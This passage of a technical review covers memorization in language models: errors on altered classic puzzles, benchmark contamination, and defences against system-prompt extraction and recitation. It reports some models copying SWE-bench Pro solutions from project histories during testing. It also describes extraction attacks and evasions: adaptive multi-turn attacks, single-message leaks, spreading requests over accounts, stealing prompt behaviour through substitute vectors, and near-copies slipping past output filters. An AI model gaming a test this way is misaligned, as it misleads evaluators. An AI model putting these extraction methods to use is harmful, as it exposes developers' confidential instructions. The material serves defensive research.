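The Bias Trap Rate needs a baseline, however. A model that can't distinguish two similar diseases and picks between them at random will give the original diagnosis in half of the altered cases. Its Bias Trap Rate will be 50 percent even though it has no bias toward the familiar pattern. A rate well above 50 percent would be much stronger evidence of such a bias, as would a low rate of the opposite error when the same two diseases are swapped.

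The engineering and medical studies tested commercially available models on constructed problems, so their error rates don't measure how often a working engineer or doctor would get such an answer. The medical cases were deliberately hard to tell apart, whereas most patients' symptoms don't differ from a textbook case in exactly the detail that changes the diagnosis.

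## Whether memorization causes these errors

When o1 answered 12 hours to the question about the drifting boat, it gave the correct answer to a much more common question. The obvious explanation is that the model remembered the usual solution and applied it. For that to be true, four things have to hold:

1. The model met the familiar problem in training.
2. Remembering the solution lowered the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as well as working it out would have.
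3. The altered problem is similar enough to the familiar one to bring out the remembered solution.
4. The remembered solution affects the answer more than the changed words in the context do.

There is good evidence that many well-known problems appear in models' training data and that models can memorize the solutions, but much less about what happens when a model is given an altered version of one of these problems.

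### Whether models have seen the problems

Companies rarely publish their training data, and finding a problem on the web doesn't prove that a model memorized it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) makes this point about MMLU, a popular exam-style test whose questions are widely available online. A model's ability to recite the problem or its solution is more convincing evidence of memorization.

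In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from 500 real bug reports and requests in open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning named the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

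OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced details including the exact line numbers of the fix when given only a task's identifier.

GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on a different test, SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word for word. This suggests that the questioning alone didn't create the matches. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had seen, and it didn't alter the tasks. The audit shows that exposure can help a model on a familiar problem, but not that it causes errors on an altered one.

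A model can also get a suspiciously high score by copying answers it finds during the test, without having memorized them. Some models copied solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks from a project's change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

For riddles, there is evidence that the same models that made the errors had seen the real riddles in training. Fascendini and colleagues gave their nine models the first 40 percent of the words of each real riddle. Six completed a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map) almost word for word. For the boat and the other RoR-Bench problems, the evidence of exposure is mainly that such puzzles often appear in books and homework.

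### Whether training favours recall

For a text with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, the usual training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If a model gives a probability of 0.99 to the "12" at the end of the boat solution, that token adds about 0.01 to the loss, whether the model calculated the number or remembered it. Reinforcement learning that scores only final answers doesn't remove the problem, because a remembered answer gets the same reward as a calculated one.

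Memorizing an answer works for a problem that keeps recurring in the same form. If the training data contains thousands of boat problems with different speeds, learning the method helps more than remembering any one answer, because the method solves all of them. Models cope well with new numbers, which is why Yan and colleagues told their annotators that changing a number wasn't enough.

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) suggests why a model might memorize instead of learning a more general solution. When a context always has the same continuation, the model memorizes it quickly, and training then does little to push it toward a general solution. Memorization is slower when several continuations are possible, which leaves more time for general solutions to develop. A classic puzzle with one standard answer resembles a context with a single continuation, though the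 paper doesn't test such puzzles.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied the pressure to memorize while keeping the model, the data and the rest of the training fixed. They mixed the ordinary loss with a second loss, calculated after dividing the model's scores by 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharpened}}$$

Training uses only the ordinary loss when $\alpha$ is 0 and only the second loss when $\alpha$ is 1. In the second loss, dividing the scores by 0.1 makes the gaps between them ten times as large. Suppose the model is choosing between just two tokens. If the correct one trails by 1 point, the ordinary loss is 1.3 and the second loss is 10. If it leads by 1 point, the ordinary loss is 0.3 and the second loss is almost zero. The second loss therefore mainly pushes the model to rank the correct token first,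 which is enough for greedy decoding to reproduce a text.

The paper explains the effect differently, claiming that examples with a large lead for the correct token get the strongest updates. But in its own formula, the update shrinks towards zero as the lead grows. The measurements don't depend on this explanation.

For six models, the smallest with 82 million weights, the researchers put 50 questions from each of five tests into the training data, with their answers, and kept the other 950 from each test out. As $\alpha$ increased, accuracy on the 50 seen questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and test, by an estimated 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range of $\alpha$. Accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. The smallest model's, for example, went from 43.6 to 43.1 percent on a set of science questions. The overall pattern is clear, though the smallest effects may be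 noise, since a rise of 3 points is fewer than two questions out of 50.

This is causal evidence that training can increase recall of particular answers without making a model better at new questions. It doesn't show that recall causes template substitution, because the main experiments didn't alter the seen questions. To test that with the same method, a researcher could put classic puzzles into the training data and count how often each model gives the original answer to an altered version. If recall is the cause, the count should rise with $\alpha$. The models would have to be good enough to solve the altered puzzles in the first place.

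### Whether a resemblance brings out the old solution

The riddle study links memory to these errors most directly. Fascendini and colleagues scored how closely each model's completion of a riddle matched the original, then compared that score with the model's accuracy. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the real riddle but 0.76 times as high on the altered one. Starting from the average scores, accuracy would rise from about 85 to 89 percent on real riddles and fall from about 51 to 44 percent on altered ones.

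A simple difference in ability can't explain this pattern, since better models should do better on both. But the evidence is correlational. The riddles that models know best may also be the ones whose altered versions are most confusing, and the researchers' statistical control for difficulty may not fully correct for this.

On RoR-Bench, however, Yan and colleagues found that models that scored higher on the original problems also tended to score higher on the altered ones, with a correlation of about 0.72. General ability evidently affects both scores, and it may hide any harm that better recall does to scores on the altered problems.

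It's also unclear how close the resemblance has to be. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added neutral introductory sentences to school mathematics problems, such as one about solving the problem step by step. Models that had over-memorized their fine-tuning data then scored 1.7 points lower on average than normally fine-tuned ones. These were test problems, so the result shows that the models were fragile but doesn't directly measure recall. Still, if a neutral introduction can disturb a heavily memorized response, a changed condition might too. Template substitution probably needs a looser memory of how a puzzle goes, rather than of its exact words.

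### Why the changed words might lose

In Farahani and colleagues' tests, small models almost always followed a false statement in the context over a fact in their weights. Models follow a changed word in a puzzle less reliably, perhaps because a false statement supplies an answer, while the word "drifts" only changes how to calculate one.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, investigated whether models rely more on a final answer or on the reasoning that leads to it. They used the altered text problems from RoR-Bench and added different hints to the prompt. The reasoning came from the models themselves, after they had seen the correct answer. Five models took every version of the test, and these are their average scores:

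| Added to the altered problem | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5 |
| Reasoning that includes the answer | 77.0 |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.8 |
| The same reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5 |
| Nothing | 28.6 |

The paper reports a drop of 26.9 points between the visible answer and the masked one, but that figure compares an average over ten models with an average over five. When both averages cover the same five models, the drop is 31.6 points.

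The researchers also gave the models conflicting hints. The models averaged 56.6 percent when given the correct answer with the original problem's reasoning, and 41.4 percent when given the correct reasoning with the original problem's answer. All five models scored higher with the correct answer than with the correct reasoning, though for one version of Grok 3 the gap was only 3 points. When both hints came from the original problem, the average was 8.1 percent.

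The experiment by Wu and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that the models' memory is anchored mainly to answers, because every hint was in the context. A model could score well with the first hint by copying it, since only the final answer was graded. Masked reasoning also doubled the models' scores compared with no hint, so they were using the reasoning as well. The more useful finding for readers of model output is that the models openly cited the supplied answer in only about 20 percent of cases, so an explanation can look like an independent derivation even when the answer came first.

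A comparison with RoR-Bench shows that the old solution isn't always harmful. When Yan and colleagues showed DeepSeek-R1 the original problem and its solution as an example, its score on the altered problems rose from 22.7 to 28.4 percent. When Wu and colleagues gave the same model the original's answer and reasoning as hints for the altered problem, its score fell from 23.4 to 7.0 percent. Seeing both problems in Yan and colleagues' prompt probably made the change easier to notice. If so, the effect of the old solution depends on whether the model treats it as belonging to a different problem, and nothing identifies a solution recalled from the weights as belonging to a different problem.

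Neither study shows whether models recall an answer or a method from their weights. Changing a number along with the condition would help distinguish the two. If the boat drifted downstream for 6 hours instead of 8, the correct return time would be 1.5 hours. A model that recalled the old answer would give 12 hours, while one that recalled the old method would calculate 18 × 6 ÷ 12 and give 9. In Yang and Wang's engineering tests, the numbers were new and many wrong answers matched a textbook shortcut, so those models must have applied a familiar method.

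### Other explanations and how to test them

An altered problem may be harder than the original, and accuracy would then fall even if the model had seen neither. A tester can check this by using problems that are as hard as the altered one but have no famous original, or by comparing the model's results with people's. In the riddle study, adults found the altered riddles easier than the real ones, but the models on average did worse on them, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the models' errors.

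A model might also take "drifts" for a typing error, although the instruction to read RoR-Bench problems literally recovered only about 5 of the 52 points lost. An instruction may not fully overcome such an assumption. A stricter control is to state the change in a way that can't be a typing error, for example by adding that the engine is off. The tester could also first ask the model to list any likely mistakes in the question, since a model that suspects an error should be able to point to it.

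Some answers may only seem wrong because the question is ambiguous. Yan and colleagues told annotators to avoid questions like one about a race in space where nobody can hear the starting gun, because a model could reasonably assume that the race is inside a space station. But the annotators knew what each change was supposed to do, so they could easily have missed other readings. A control would be to give the altered problems to people who haven't seen the originals and discard any they disagree on.

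The alternative to memorization that is hardest to rule out is a general habit, such as using every number in a question or expecting every problem to have a solution. On the unsolvable RoR-Bench problems, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13.1 to 58.1 percent when the prompt contained both the instruction to read literally and an example of a different unsolvable problem. The example gave no information about the familiar solution to the problem being tested, so a general expectation that problems can be solved probably caused much of the original failure. DeepSeek-R1's score rose only from 3.1 to 11.3 percent.

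*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) has the same difficulty with puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. After researchers modified the examples, some models gave answers that contradicted them. The models might have remembered the published answers or relied on patterns from widely used languages. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests testing models on newly written puzzles in extinct languages.

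Another check is to edit or paraphrase the question. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a model that relies on memory should tend to keep its answer when a small edit changes the meaning, and may fail when a paraphrase preserves it. A model that reasons should change its answer after the edit and still be able to answer the paraphrase.

A more thorough method is to disguise the problem. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) uses a cipher to hide which language a text is in, replacing vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants so that the text still looks like a natural language. The model then has to work from the text rather than from what it knows about the language. The boat problem could be disguised as one about a person on a moving walkway who stands still in one direction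 and walks in the other.

A disguise can make a problem harder in itself, as it did for the probability paradoxes that Avena and colleagues tested. The tester therefore needs four versions, the original and the altered problem, each in familiar and disguised form. If $A$ is accuracy, the effect of familiarity is

$$(A_{\text{familiar, original}} - A_{\text{familiar, altered}}) - (A_{\text{disguised, original}} - A_{\text{disguised, altered}})$$

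Suppose accuracy falls from 86 to 30 percent on the familiar versions and from 75 to 60 percent on the disguised ones. The drops are 56 and 15 points, so familiarity would account for 41 points. Extra difficulty, ambiguity and general habits should affect both pairs about equally, as long as the disguise preserves the wording that triggers them. This test wouldn't rule out the possibility that the model treats the change as a typing error, because that also requires recognizing the original.

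### How recall and reasoning can grow together

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, measured recall with puzzles that a program can alter without making them much harder. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "At least one of us is a knave" and Bob says "Ann is a knave". If Ann were lying, both would be knights, but knights can't lie, so Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Ann instead says "We are both knaves", she is a knave and Bob is a knight.

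The researchers' memorization score is

$$M = A \times (1-C)$$

where $A$ is the share of puzzles the model solves and $C$ is the share of those that it still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 40 percent of those survive the change, it still solves 36 and loses 54. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54.

A low score doesn't mean that the model is reasoning. A model that solves 10 of 100 puzzles, then fails the altered versions of 6 of those, scores 0.06 because it solved so few to begin with. A model can also score above zero without memorizing anything. If it solves each puzzle, original or altered, with the same independent probability $q$, its expected score is $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25, well below a score of 0.54.

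Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. The scores reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. They were generally higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones, and higher when a puzzle's logic was changed than when only its wording was. This is good evidence that the models had memorized many of the puzzles.

The score's main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish a memorized solution from a learned habit. When puzzles defined knights as liars and knaves as truthful, accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorization score was about 0.8. The researchers suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. The fine-tuning puzzles had also used the normal definitions, so the models could have learned the convention without memorizing any particular puzzle.

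The models also got better at puzzles they hadn't seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 percent of new ones, up from almost none. Guessing would succeed once in 256 attempts, and there are about $10^{24}$ possible puzzles of this size, so neither guessing nor memorized answers can explain the improvement. Llama3-8B improved even after training on answers that each contained at least one mistake, although GPT-4o-mini did not.

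Memorization and reasoning increased during the same training. As Llama3-8B trained for longer, its memorization score rose, but of the puzzles it had solved, it failed a smaller share after they were changed. Both can happen because the score multiplies the share of puzzles solved by the share of those failed after the change, and the model was solving more puzzles overall. For example, a model that solves 40 percent and then fails four-fifths of those scores 0.32, while one that solves 95 percent and then fails half scores 0.475.

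A model that recites the solution to one problem may therefore be able to reason through another. In the same study, o1 solved 86 percent of newly generated puzzles with eight people and 67 percent of those with eighteen, without fine-tuning. It still failed the boat problem, which takes one multiplication and one division once the reader notices that the boat is drifting.

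## Defences and what each one protects against

A defence against one kind of unwanted output usually does nothing about the others.

### Keeping secrets out of the system prompt

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers to keep passwords, access keys and lists of user permissions in systems that the model can't read. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits each customer to $5,000 of transactions a day. A leak would reveal the limit, but the more serious fault is that the bank relies on the model to enforce it. Anyone who gets the model to ignore the rule can exceed the limit without seeing the prompt. Payment software that checks every transaction would enforce the limit even if the model ignored it.

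Keeping secrets out of the prompt protects them however the model behaves, because a model can't copy text it never receives. Developers then have to build security checks outside the model. But some private information has to reach the model, such as the social security number a personal assistant needs to fill in a form. The rest of the prompt can still leak, and OWASP points out that attackers can work out many of a chatbot's rules just by watching how it responds.

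### Detecting extraction attempts

If the instructions have to stay in the context, a developer can try to block the requests that extract them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a detector that screens users' messages before they reach the model. Attackers often rephrase the same request many times, so AdvGuard compares messages with one another as well as checking each one separately.

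AdvGuard first uses a small classifier to give each message a risk score from 0 to 1, and it can block a message that scores above 0.8. It links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, so repeated attempts at the same thing form a growing cluster. Once a cluster has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its links are unusually numerous and strong. A small neural network then examines the pattern of links to distinguish an attack from harmless repetition, such as a user revising an essay. If it finds an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

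The researchers tested AdvGuard on four sets of attacks mixed with five kinds of harmless messages. It caught 91 to 100 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of the harmless messages. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

They also ran two automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The table shows the range of results across both attacks and four open models. The first column of figures is the share of attempts that recovered the whole prompt word for word, sometimes with other text around it. The second shows how close the recovered text is in meaning to the original, where 1 is the closest match.

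| Defence | Whole prompt recovered | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74–98% | 0.81–0.99 |
| Protective instructions around the user's message | 37–95% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Output filter | 9–33% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Rewritten prompt that is harder to extract | 1–14% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 0–3% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 1–9% | 0.02–0.25 |

PromptKeeper tests each answer for signs of a leak and replaces suspicious ones with answers generated from a dummy prompt. It did slightly better than AdvGuard in this test, but it needs control over how the model generates text. AdvGuard needs only the users' messages, so a company can put it in front of a model it rents.

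AdvGuard's main weakness is against attacks that succeed with a single message. In the random-code test by Serpa and colleagues, many models revealed the code after one message. One message can't form a cluster, so only the first classifier could have stopped it. That classifier caught at least 95 percent of attacks in one of Nayan and colleagues' tests but 69 percent in another. All the test prompts were in English. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts.

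The percentages from the mixed tests understate the problem of false alarms, because one in ten test messages was an attack. If only one message in 10,000 were an attack in real use, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless messages would flag about 100 of them for every attack.

### Replacing the prompt with a vector

*You Can’t Steal Nothing* (2025) describes a way to take the system prompt out of the context and keep its effect. The method, called SysVec, turns the instructions into a list of numbers, or vector, and adds it to the model's internal state at one layer:

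$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original state, $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. To find $v$, the researchers collected the model's answers to the same questions with and without the written prompt. They then adjusted $v$ to make the answers given with the prompt more likely and those given without it less likely. They did not change the model's weights.

The tests used three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights and the prompts of five customised chatbots. GPT-4o rated how closely the extracted text resembled the real prompt, from 1 to 10. The most successful attack on Llama-3-8B scored 8.4 against a written prompt and 3.6 against the vector. Adding a warning to the written prompt lowered the score only to 7.9. The model followed its instructions almost as well with the vector, scoring 7.32, as with the written prompt, scoring 7.35. With no prompt, it scored 3.49.

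Training a vector took about 27 minutes on one processor, and the model then answered faster because it had less text to process. But the method requires access to the model's internal states, so a company that rents a model would need the provider's help. The vector also has to be retrained whenever the instructions change, though in one test, starting from the old vector cut the training time by 46 percent.

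Information about the instructions can still leak through the model's descriptions of itself. A score of 3.6 is well above the minimum, and a model that behaves like a Stoic philosopher can easily describe itself as one. The researchers noticed that these descriptions varied in wording but had similar meanings. The model was apparently describing its behaviour in new words, since it had no text to copy.

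An attacker can also steal the behaviour itself. The researchers considered an attacker who had a copy of the same model, knew which layer held the vector and could see the target's token probabilities. After 5,000 requests, this attacker could train a substitute vector that scored 6.89 for following the instructions, compared with 7.80 for the real one. Converting the substitute back into text gave prompts that scored only 3.35. They blame the low score mainly on the conversion tool, which produces text much shorter than a typical system prompt, so a better tool might recover more.

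That test covered one model and one prompt, and few attackers would have so much access, but it suggests that a vector protects a prompt's wording better than the behaviour the prompt produces. A company that mainly wants to stop competitors from imitating its chatbot gains less protection than the leakage scores indicate.

Developers can also move instructions into the model's weights. The SysVec paper tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on answers that followed the instructions. The fine-tuned model leaked about as little as the vector did, but followed the instructions less well, scoring 5.84. Anthropic trained Claude on the text of the "soul document", and Claude Opus 4.5 recited it. A model can therefore recite instructions from its weights instead of copying them from the context, at least when the training data includes their wording.

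### Removing duplicates from training data

Since repetition makes a text easier to memorize, developers try to remove repeated texts before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Software first finds identical documents by comparing a short code computed from each one's contents. MinHash then finds documents that share many short sequences of tokens, and a slower comparison by edit distance confirms the matches. The developers accept that this will sometimes remove documents that aren't duplicates, because the procedure has to run quickly on a very large collection.

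Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that a model trained on the original data had memorized 3.6 percent of the passages that occurred in it fewer than 35 times, while a model trained after exact duplicates were removed had memorized 1.2 percent of them. For passages that occurred more than about 100 times, removing duplicates made no difference. The researchers suspect that the deduplication software missed some copies.

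Removing duplicates from the training data is one of the few defences that can also improve a model. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training collection, compares models trained on 350 billion tokens before and after duplicates were removed. Performance generally improved, though the gains varied widely by language.

Deduplication that compares whole documents misses a passage quoted in many otherwise different documents. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that deleting all those documents would also remove their original content. Some developers therefore remove repeated paragraphs or lines instead.

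Copies with small changes are harder to catch. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers put ten copies of a made-up sequence into a model's training data, then repeated the experiment with four tokens changed in the copies. The changes only reduced a statistical test's score for detecting that the model had trained on the sequence from 0.90 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet the altered copies could get past software that looks for 50 identical tokens in a row. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in the published version of this research, a slightly altered copy has about 0.8 times the effect of an exact one.

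The score shows that a model can combine what it learns from several imperfect copies, but not whether anyone could extract the sequence.

Removing duplicates also can't protect a text that a developer repeats on purpose, as Anthropic may have done with Claude's guidelines. A model can still recite a text that appeared only once in its training data, as Barmina and colleagues found Comma sometimes did.

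### Skipping tokens during training

Developers can also change what a model learns from each copy. A method called Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_t g_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The value of $g_t$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the skipped tokens, but training never directly raises their probability, so a model reciting the passage has to guess them. If training skips 2 percent of tokens, a 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model had a 50 percent chance of guessing each one correctly, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in 1,000 attempts.

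The gaps have to be in the same places every time the passage appears, or the model would learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. The software therefore uses the preceding tokens to decide whether to skip the next one.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared Goldfish loss with ordinary training on passages from old books. It measured overlap with Rouge-L, the length of the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. After 128 exposures to a passage, an 8-billion-weight model with ordinary training scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. Skipping 2 percent of tokens did not reduce their scores on other tasks.

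*Apertus* (2025) used the method for models of 8 and 70 billion weights, the predecessors of Apertus 1.5. When the larger model continued passages it had seen 128 times, the average overlap with the original text was 0.18, the same as for passages it had never seen. Greedy decoding often sent the model into loops, which would lower the overlap even if it had memorized the text. The developers therefore repeated the test with sampling, which mostly avoided the loops, and got the same result.

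Near copies also defeat this method. Of 10,672 passages tested, the Apertus models reproduced 22 with an overlap of at least 0.7, all from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The software used the previous 50 tokens to determine whether to skip the next one, so a single different token could change the result. The test passages had a line break about every 21 tokens, while web versions had breaks in other places. Training therefore skipped different tokens in each version, and the models could learn tokens skipped in one version from another. If training skips 2 percent of tokens independently in two versions, it skips the same token in both only once in 2,500 tokens.

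The method should also give little protection to short secrets. With 2 percent of tokens skipped, about nine in ten five-token phone numbers would contain no skipped token. Skipping more tokens would help, but *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) found that models trained this way became worse at predicting text as the share of skipped tokens rose.

Skipping tokens also may not protect text that a model memorized before the skipping began. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers continued training existing models of 70 and 405 billion weights on Wikipedia pages and skipped half the tokens. Exact recitation fell to about the level for pages outside that training, but it rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorized the skipped tokens in its original training.

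These results concern documents, not the instructions used in post-training. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that penalizes a model for becoming much more confident about a short sequence of tokens than it was before fine-tuning. The original model has to run alongside the new one throughout, so training takes more compute.

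### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model. During training, the software caps the size of each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise. If an outcome has probability $P_0$ when a particular example is absent from the data, its probability when the example is present is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon}P_0 + \delta$$

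Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion weights, with $\varepsilon$ at most 2 and $\delta$ at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one example. If a model trained this way without a particular sequence had a one-in-a-billion chance of outputting a certain phone number, adding that sequence to the training data could raise the chance to at most 7.5 in a billion.

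VaultGemma's developers prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate recitation, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had recited some. This is the strongest result for any defence against recitation, but the defence greatly reduced the model's ability. VaultGemma answered 11 percent of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3 1B. The developers compare its overall ability to that of models from about five years earlier.

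The guarantee also weakens when the training data repeats a text, because each copy counts as a separate example. VaultGemma's training could include the same document up to seven times. With seven copies, the upper limit in the phone-number example rises from 7.5 in a billion to about one in 800. The actual risk may be lower, and the test found no such leak. But a phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages would have no meaningful guarantee.

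Pretraining with differential privacy doesn't protect data that a developer adds later. Noor and colleagues found that VaultGemma, which was pretrained this way, was among the models that recited contact details after ordinary fine-tuning. Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning doesn't protect private text that the model may already have memorized in pretraining.

### Filtering the output

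An output filter tries to stop the model from producing memorized text, but leaves that text in the weights. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes MemFree, which keeps a list of short word sequences from protected texts. Whenever the next token would complete one of these sequences, the filter rejects that token and the model has to choose another.

Suppose a protected story contains the sentence "The keeper climbed the tower at dusk and lit the lamp", and the filter blocks any five words in a row copied from the story. It would reject "tower", so the model might write "stairs" instead. It would later reject the "the" before "lamp", and the result could be "The keeper climbed the stairs at dusk and lit a lamp". No five-word sequence matches, but nine of the eleven words are the same.

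A filter for exact matches can turn verbatim recitation into near-verbatim recitation. If it blocks sequences of ten tokens, a model can pass by changing one token in ten, and the output would still count as approximately memorized in the VaultGemma test. *SCOPE* (2025) notes that paraphrases and minor edits may get past MemFree. Blocking shorter sequences catches more, but at three words the filter would start rejecting ordinary phrases that also occur in a protected text.

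Models can produce inexact copies of memorized text even without a filter that blocks exact ones. The long book passages that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from commercial models were often inexact. Lemley and Cooper note that models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody has managed to extract word for word.

The output filter in Nayan and colleagues' tests had the same weakness when used to stop copying. It reduced complete leaks to between 9 and 33 percent, but the recovered text was often still fairly close in meaning to the prompt.

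A filter also protects only the texts on its list, so it can't protect a person's phone number if the developer doesn't know the model has memorized it. It can also interfere with legitimate copying, such as when a user asks the model to check the punctuation of a quotation. Filters for repeated-token inputs and the attention-sink patch are narrower because each blocks only one way of reaching memorized text.

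### Publishing the instructions

A developer can publish the text instead of trying to prevent a leak. Once Anthropic had published Claude's constitution, extracting the same text from the model no longer revealed anything confidential. Publication also makes a supposed leak easier to investigate, because anyone can compare the output with the official text.

The model can still recite what it has memorized. After the developer revises the instructions, the model may recite an old version, which a user might mistake for the current rules. Publishing the instructions could even increase memorization in later models if copies spread across the web and into their training data.

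A company that publishes its instructions also gives up any advantage it had from keeping them private, and attackers can read the exceptions to its rules without having to extract them. OWASP's view is that attackers can discover many of these rules anyway, which would make the loss smaller. A developer can publish a prompt safely only after removing passwords and private data from it. Publication can't protect other people's information in the model's weights, because disclosing that information is the harm.

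### Reducing template substitution

The simplest remedy for template substitution is a prompt that tells the model to check the question. On RoR-Bench, telling models to read each problem literally helped only a little. Yan and colleagues also tried adding examples to the prompt. These are the average gains for nine models:

| Added to the prompt | Gain on altered problems, in points |
|---|---|
| The original problem and its solution | 5.2 |
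| The original problem, its solution and the instruction to read literally | 12.5 |
| One other altered problem and its solution | 3.8 |
| Five other altered problems and their solutions | 10.3 |

The largest gain raised o1's score on altered problems from 30 to 49 percent, still far below its score on the originals. This gain is the hardest to get in practice, because the developer has to know which familiar problem a user's question resembles. Showing the model five other altered problems doesn't require that knowledge, but it makes every prompt longer.

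Examples helped more with problems that have no solution. The instruction to read literally raised scores by 10.8 points on average, and combining it with an example of another unsolvable problem raised them by 27.3 points. Even then, o1 recognized only 41 percent of the unsolvable problems.

These prompts can also hurt performance. With the instruction to read literally, scores on the original text problems fell by about 3 points on average. On the altered image problems, the same instruction raised GPT-4.5's score from 18 to 41 percent but lowered Nova Pro's from 52 to 36 percent. Letting models mark a problem as flawed had similarly mixed effects in the engineering tests.

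None of this tests a prompt that makes the model list a problem's stated conditions before solving it. Such a prompt might have helped with the drifting boat, since o1 would have had to write down that the boat was drifting. But a model can copy a condition correctly and still ignore it in the calculation.

Testing a model on altered problems before release shows a developer where to expect the error, though it doesn't correct it. The problems should come from the work the model will do. For example, a company that uses a model to check beams could generate beam problems for which the usual shortcut fails, as Yang and Wang did. New problems are better than a published set because a later model may have trained on the published answers. The test also needs ordinary problems, or a model could do well by treating every problem as altered.

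Training on altered problems is a more direct remedy, but Yan and colleagues did not try it. They argued that reinforcement learning would struggle to correct the error, because it needs correct answers to reward and the models often failed all five attempts. More attempts or worked solutions might overcome this. The experiments with knights and knaves suggest another risk, since the fine-tuned models still failed when the two words swapped meanings. Training on altered boat problems might similarly teach a model to check for drifting boats without making it read other questions more carefully. A fair test would therefore use kinds of alteration absent from the training data.

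### Defences by type of failure

In this table, "not tested" means that none of the studies discussed above measured the effect.

| Defence | Copied text | Recited text | Template substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping secrets out of the prompt | Prevents copying of those secrets | No effect | No effect |
| Detecting extraction attempts | Large reduction in English tests | Not tested | No effect |
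| Replacing the prompt with a vector | Protects wording better than behaviour | No effect on text already in the weights | Not tested |
| Removing duplicates | No effect | Reduces it, but misses near copies | Not tested |
| Skipping tokens in training | No effect | Large reduction for long texts, except near copies | Not tested |
| Differentially private training | No effect | None detected after pretraining, at a high cost in ability | Not tested |
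| Output filters | Reduce exact leaks | Block exact matches, but miss near-verbatim text | No effect |
| Publishing the instructions | Removes the secret, not the copying | Removes the secret, not the memorization | No effect |
| Prompts to check the question | No effect | No effect | Gains of about 4 to 13 points on altered text problems |
| Tests with altered problems | No effect | No effect | Reveal the error, but don't correct it |
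| Training on altered problems | No effect | Not tested | Not tested |
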